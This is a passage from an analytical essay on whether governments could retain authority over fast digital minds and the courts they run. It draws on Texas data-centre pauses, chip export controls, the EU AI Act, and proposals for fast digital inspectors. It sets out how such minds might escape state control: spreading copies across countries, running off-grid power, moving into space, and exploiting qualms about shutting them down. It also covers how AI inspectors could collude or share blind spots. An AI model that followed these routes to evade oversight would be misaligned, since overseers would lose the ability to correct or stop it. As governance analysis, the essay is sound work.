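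He thought the dignified parts were useful because governments must win authority before they can use it, and people obey more out of habit and reverence than calculation. Digital courts might therefore benefit from keeping a human parliament, because people would more readily accept rulings made in its name. Humans might also be slow to notice that they had lost control, since elections and statutes would go on as before.

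The British crown, however, lost its power to a cabinet that Parliament chose and could dismiss, whereas digital judges might not answer to anyone humans had elected.

### A test for effective authority

These accounts suggest a test. A state has effective authority over a private decision if it is likely to learn of the decision and can then either reverse it before it does lasting harm or punish the people or minds responsible heavily enough that they would rather have complied.

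A state that can enforce its law may rarely have to, because private parties will adjust their decisions to what they expect it to do. Port inspectors can enforce the law against most ships, since they can board and detain them. Courts have enforced it against some DAOs, mostly by finding identifiable people to punish.

### Why the hardware matters

Digital minds need chips, electricity, cooling, land and cables, and for now these lie almost entirely within the territory of states. Large sites are hard to hide. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the six finished buildings of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, total 618 megawatts. That is roughly what half a million American homes use on average.

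The fastest minds would be the easiest to find, because on Hanson's estimates they need the most hardware and must be close together to talk to each other. A fast digital court would therefore probably be within reach of one police force.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society "needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Otherwise someone could create, imprison or mistreat a mind without anyone outside the machine knowing. They add that ordinary laws, such as those on minimum wages or gambling, would also have to apply inside computers if most people and most business were there.

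Their claim is about what society would need, and it does not show that states could provide it. If a mind could run on a laptop, the state would have to monitor everyone's laptop. A government that wanted only to oversee fast digital orders could monitor only large sites, because fast minds need so much hardware. But it would miss a single mind held prisoner on a small machine.

### What states control in 2026

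Texas recently tested how far a government can control the supply of power. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), companies had to disclose their financing, their power and water use, and who owned and controlled each project. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, while the highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts. Kern quotes the chief regulator's view that much of this load will never come, but even a fraction of it would be more than Texas could supply.

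The order had gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it might not cover sites that generated all their own power, or sites in about 50 counties outside the main grid. In September Abbott partly closed the first gap by also telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. Even so, two advocacy groups found that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres. Abbott's office denied that it had approved any permits.

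On 3 November, voters replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter pause. The environmental agency resumed its reviews that month, before the audit was public. The first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The pause gave Texas a good deal of information and stopped some growth, but it didn't affect data centres that were already running. A separate 2025 state law goes further. According to Kern, it requires large new users to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. The law is meant to protect the grid, but it shows that a state can make accepting disconnection a condition of service.

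Chips give states a different kind of control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Export controls also don't affect chips a buyer already has. If chips lasted five years, a buyer under embargo would lose about a fifth of them each year.

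The European Union's hold comes from controlling access to its market. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A recall would not stop the model from running elsewhere, so it would hurt only those who wanted European business.

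All of these measures act on companies owned by people. Digital minds that owned their hardware might be harder to pressure, since they might not need European customers or American investors. But they would still need power and new chips.

### A warrant that takes 2.7 years

If police need one day to get a warrant, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 2.7 years before they arrive. In that time, a digital court could hear a case, rule on it, hear an appeal and carry out the result. The copies involved could also delete themselves.

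Gathering information takes even longer. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story, reports that 93% of 465 projects had answered the auditors' questions by 5 November. That was 94 days after Abbott's order, or about 257 subjective years. The state would have to require hosting companies, which own the computers, to keep records automatically, because requesting them later would be useless.

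A slow state could still reverse some decisions. A digital court might decide in half an hour that a factory should change hands, but the new owner would need days to take over the building, and officials could intervene in the meantime. They could also intervene if the decision concerned money held in a bank that the state supervises. The state would have much less chance of reversing a decision whose effect was entirely inside a computer, such as one to copy or delete a mind.

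Punishment depends less on speed, because a state does not have to check every ruling. Suppose private digital courts issue 100,000 rulings a day and officials can examine 1,000 of them. A court that gains $1,000 from an unlawful ruling then has a 1% chance of being caught, so a fine of a little over $100,000 would deter it, provided officials could collect that much. If officials wrongly fined one honest ruling in every thousand they checked, about one honest court a day would lose $100,000. The loss would average only about $1 per ruling issued, but that one court would bear all of it.

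Delay can weaken a fine too. To a fast digital mind, 30 days could be 82 subjective years. If that mind valued a dollar 5% less for each subjective year it had to wait, a $1 million fine due in 30 days would deter it about as much as an immediate fine of $15,000. A firm that owned buildings and planned in calendar time would be easier to deter.

### Blunt and fine control

A state has fine control over a digital order if it can change one ruling and leave the rest alone, and blunt control if it can act only on the whole system, by cutting the power or seizing the machines. As digital orders get faster, states lose most of their fine control before their blunt control, because people need time to read a ruling but can cut the power without reading any.

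Using a blunt form of control does a lot of damage, so smaller harms may go unpunished. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who lets a subordinate act without approval and can stop the work later only at great harm to herself. She steps in only when letting the work continue would harm her more, and they give the impeachment of a president as an example. Suppose a data centre hosts a digital court and provides people with services worth $20 million a day, and a state could punish the court by cutting the centre's power for five days. The power cut would cost people $100 million. If one of the court's rulings unfairly costs a town $3 million, the state does better to let it stand. Even 33 such rulings would cost $99 million in total, which is less than the power cut.

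The threat is more credible if the state looks ahead. A five-day cut that prevented 100 later rulings of the same kind would save $300 million. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without a formal model, that a patient boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. A state could do the same with digital courts, but the courts would then know roughly how much harm it would tolerate.

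States could also use measures between a fine and a blackout, such as ordering a data centre to run at reduced power. If Hanson is right that cost rises in proportion to speed, cutting a site's power by half would roughly halve either the speed of its minds or their number. A government could require a digital court to run at human speed while officials reviewed a disputed ruling. That would give people time to read the case, but it would delay everyone else who used the court, and they might move their business to a country without such a rule.

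### What would weaken the threat

A clan with copies in many countries could survive a blackout in one of them. Bostrom and Shulman expect that any single state would find it hard to control large groups of minds that share a goal and do not care about their individual survival. But moving minds abroad is harder than changing a ship's flag, because a small country can open a ship register with an office and a website, but it needs power stations and large numbers of chips to host many fast minds.

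Sites with their own power would also be less exposed to the grid operator. Kern finds that the Texas projects that are going ahead tend to have their own supply, including an off-grid plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft. These sites would still be exposed to officials who control their gas pipelines, permits or access roads.

Dependence may be a greater weakness in a state's hold. Abilene expects about $30 million a year from its data centre despite a tax break, by Oracle's account, and its sales tax revenue was already 34% higher than the year before. A town can become reluctant to lose a site like that long before the site contains any digital minds. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers relied on digital minds, cutting off their power could kill people. If digital minds also ran the power stations, a government could not be sure that its order to cut the supply would be carried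 out unless people could still reach the switches.

Cutting the power could also be wrong. If digital minds have moral status, meaning their interests matter for their own sake, a blackout at a large site would punish every mind there for what a few had done. For minds with saved copies that could be restarted later, this would be something like a forced coma, but unsaved minds would be lost. A state that took these minds' interests seriously might find its strongest threat too cruel to use, and the minds could exploit that.

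Facilities in space could put hardware out of reach of the police. Bostrom and Shulman point out that nearly all the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, and argue that a society with access to them could grow until other societies were powerless against it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a spacecraft under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, much as a ship falls under the law of its flag state. Bostrom and Shulman want stronger agreements. As long as space facilities need replacement chips and launches from Earth, states could cut off their supplies, but this would be a slow way to enforce a ruling.

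### What would strengthen it

A few governments could limit how fast digital orders grew anywhere, because chip production is extremely concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Digital minds could get around this by designing and building their own factories, but that would take time, and faster thinking speeds up construction only so much. A factory that takes three years to build would take 3,000 subjective years for minds running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson, however, expects factories in an em economy to double their output within weeks, which would weaken this hold.

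Agreements between states would make it less useful for a clan to spread its copies across countries. If a clan has a tenth of its hardware in each of ten countries, one country can take away only 10% of it, but eight acting together can take 80%. The other two would then gain by offering the clan a home. The eight could discourage this by refusing to supply them with new chips, so the agreement would be much easier to enforce if the eight controlled chip production. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination could help either side. Stronger states could break up cartels of digital firms, but firms that cooperated more easily could block regulation.

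States could recover some detailed control by using digital inspectors as fast as the minds they watched. In Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, an inspector would have full access to a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public, so anyone could check what it did. A company could then accept inspection without giving away its secrets. They add that encryption might make some things easier to hide. Public code would also let a criminal practise against an exact copy of the inspector.

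Inspectors also need to know where the digital minds are and what activity counts as unusual. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments could license AI agents for particular kinds of work, as they license lawyers, or allow them to trade only on approved platforms that keep records. They also argue that regulators need to see inside AI companies. A regulator can test a finished car without visiting the factory, but cannot judge a large AI model without knowing its training data and methods. Companies may still mislead inspectors, as banks have learned to game the stress tests that check whether they could survive a crisis.

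Fast inspectors could end up with effective authority. If human officials could read only a few of their reports, they would approve the rest. A state could reduce this risk by hiring two inspectors from rival makers and sending officials only the cases on which they disagreed. If the inspectors reviewed 100,000 rulings a day and disagreed on one in 10,000, officials would have ten cases a day to read. This would fail if the inspectors colluded. It would also fail if both were built on the same underlying model, since officials would never see the inspectors' shared mistakes.
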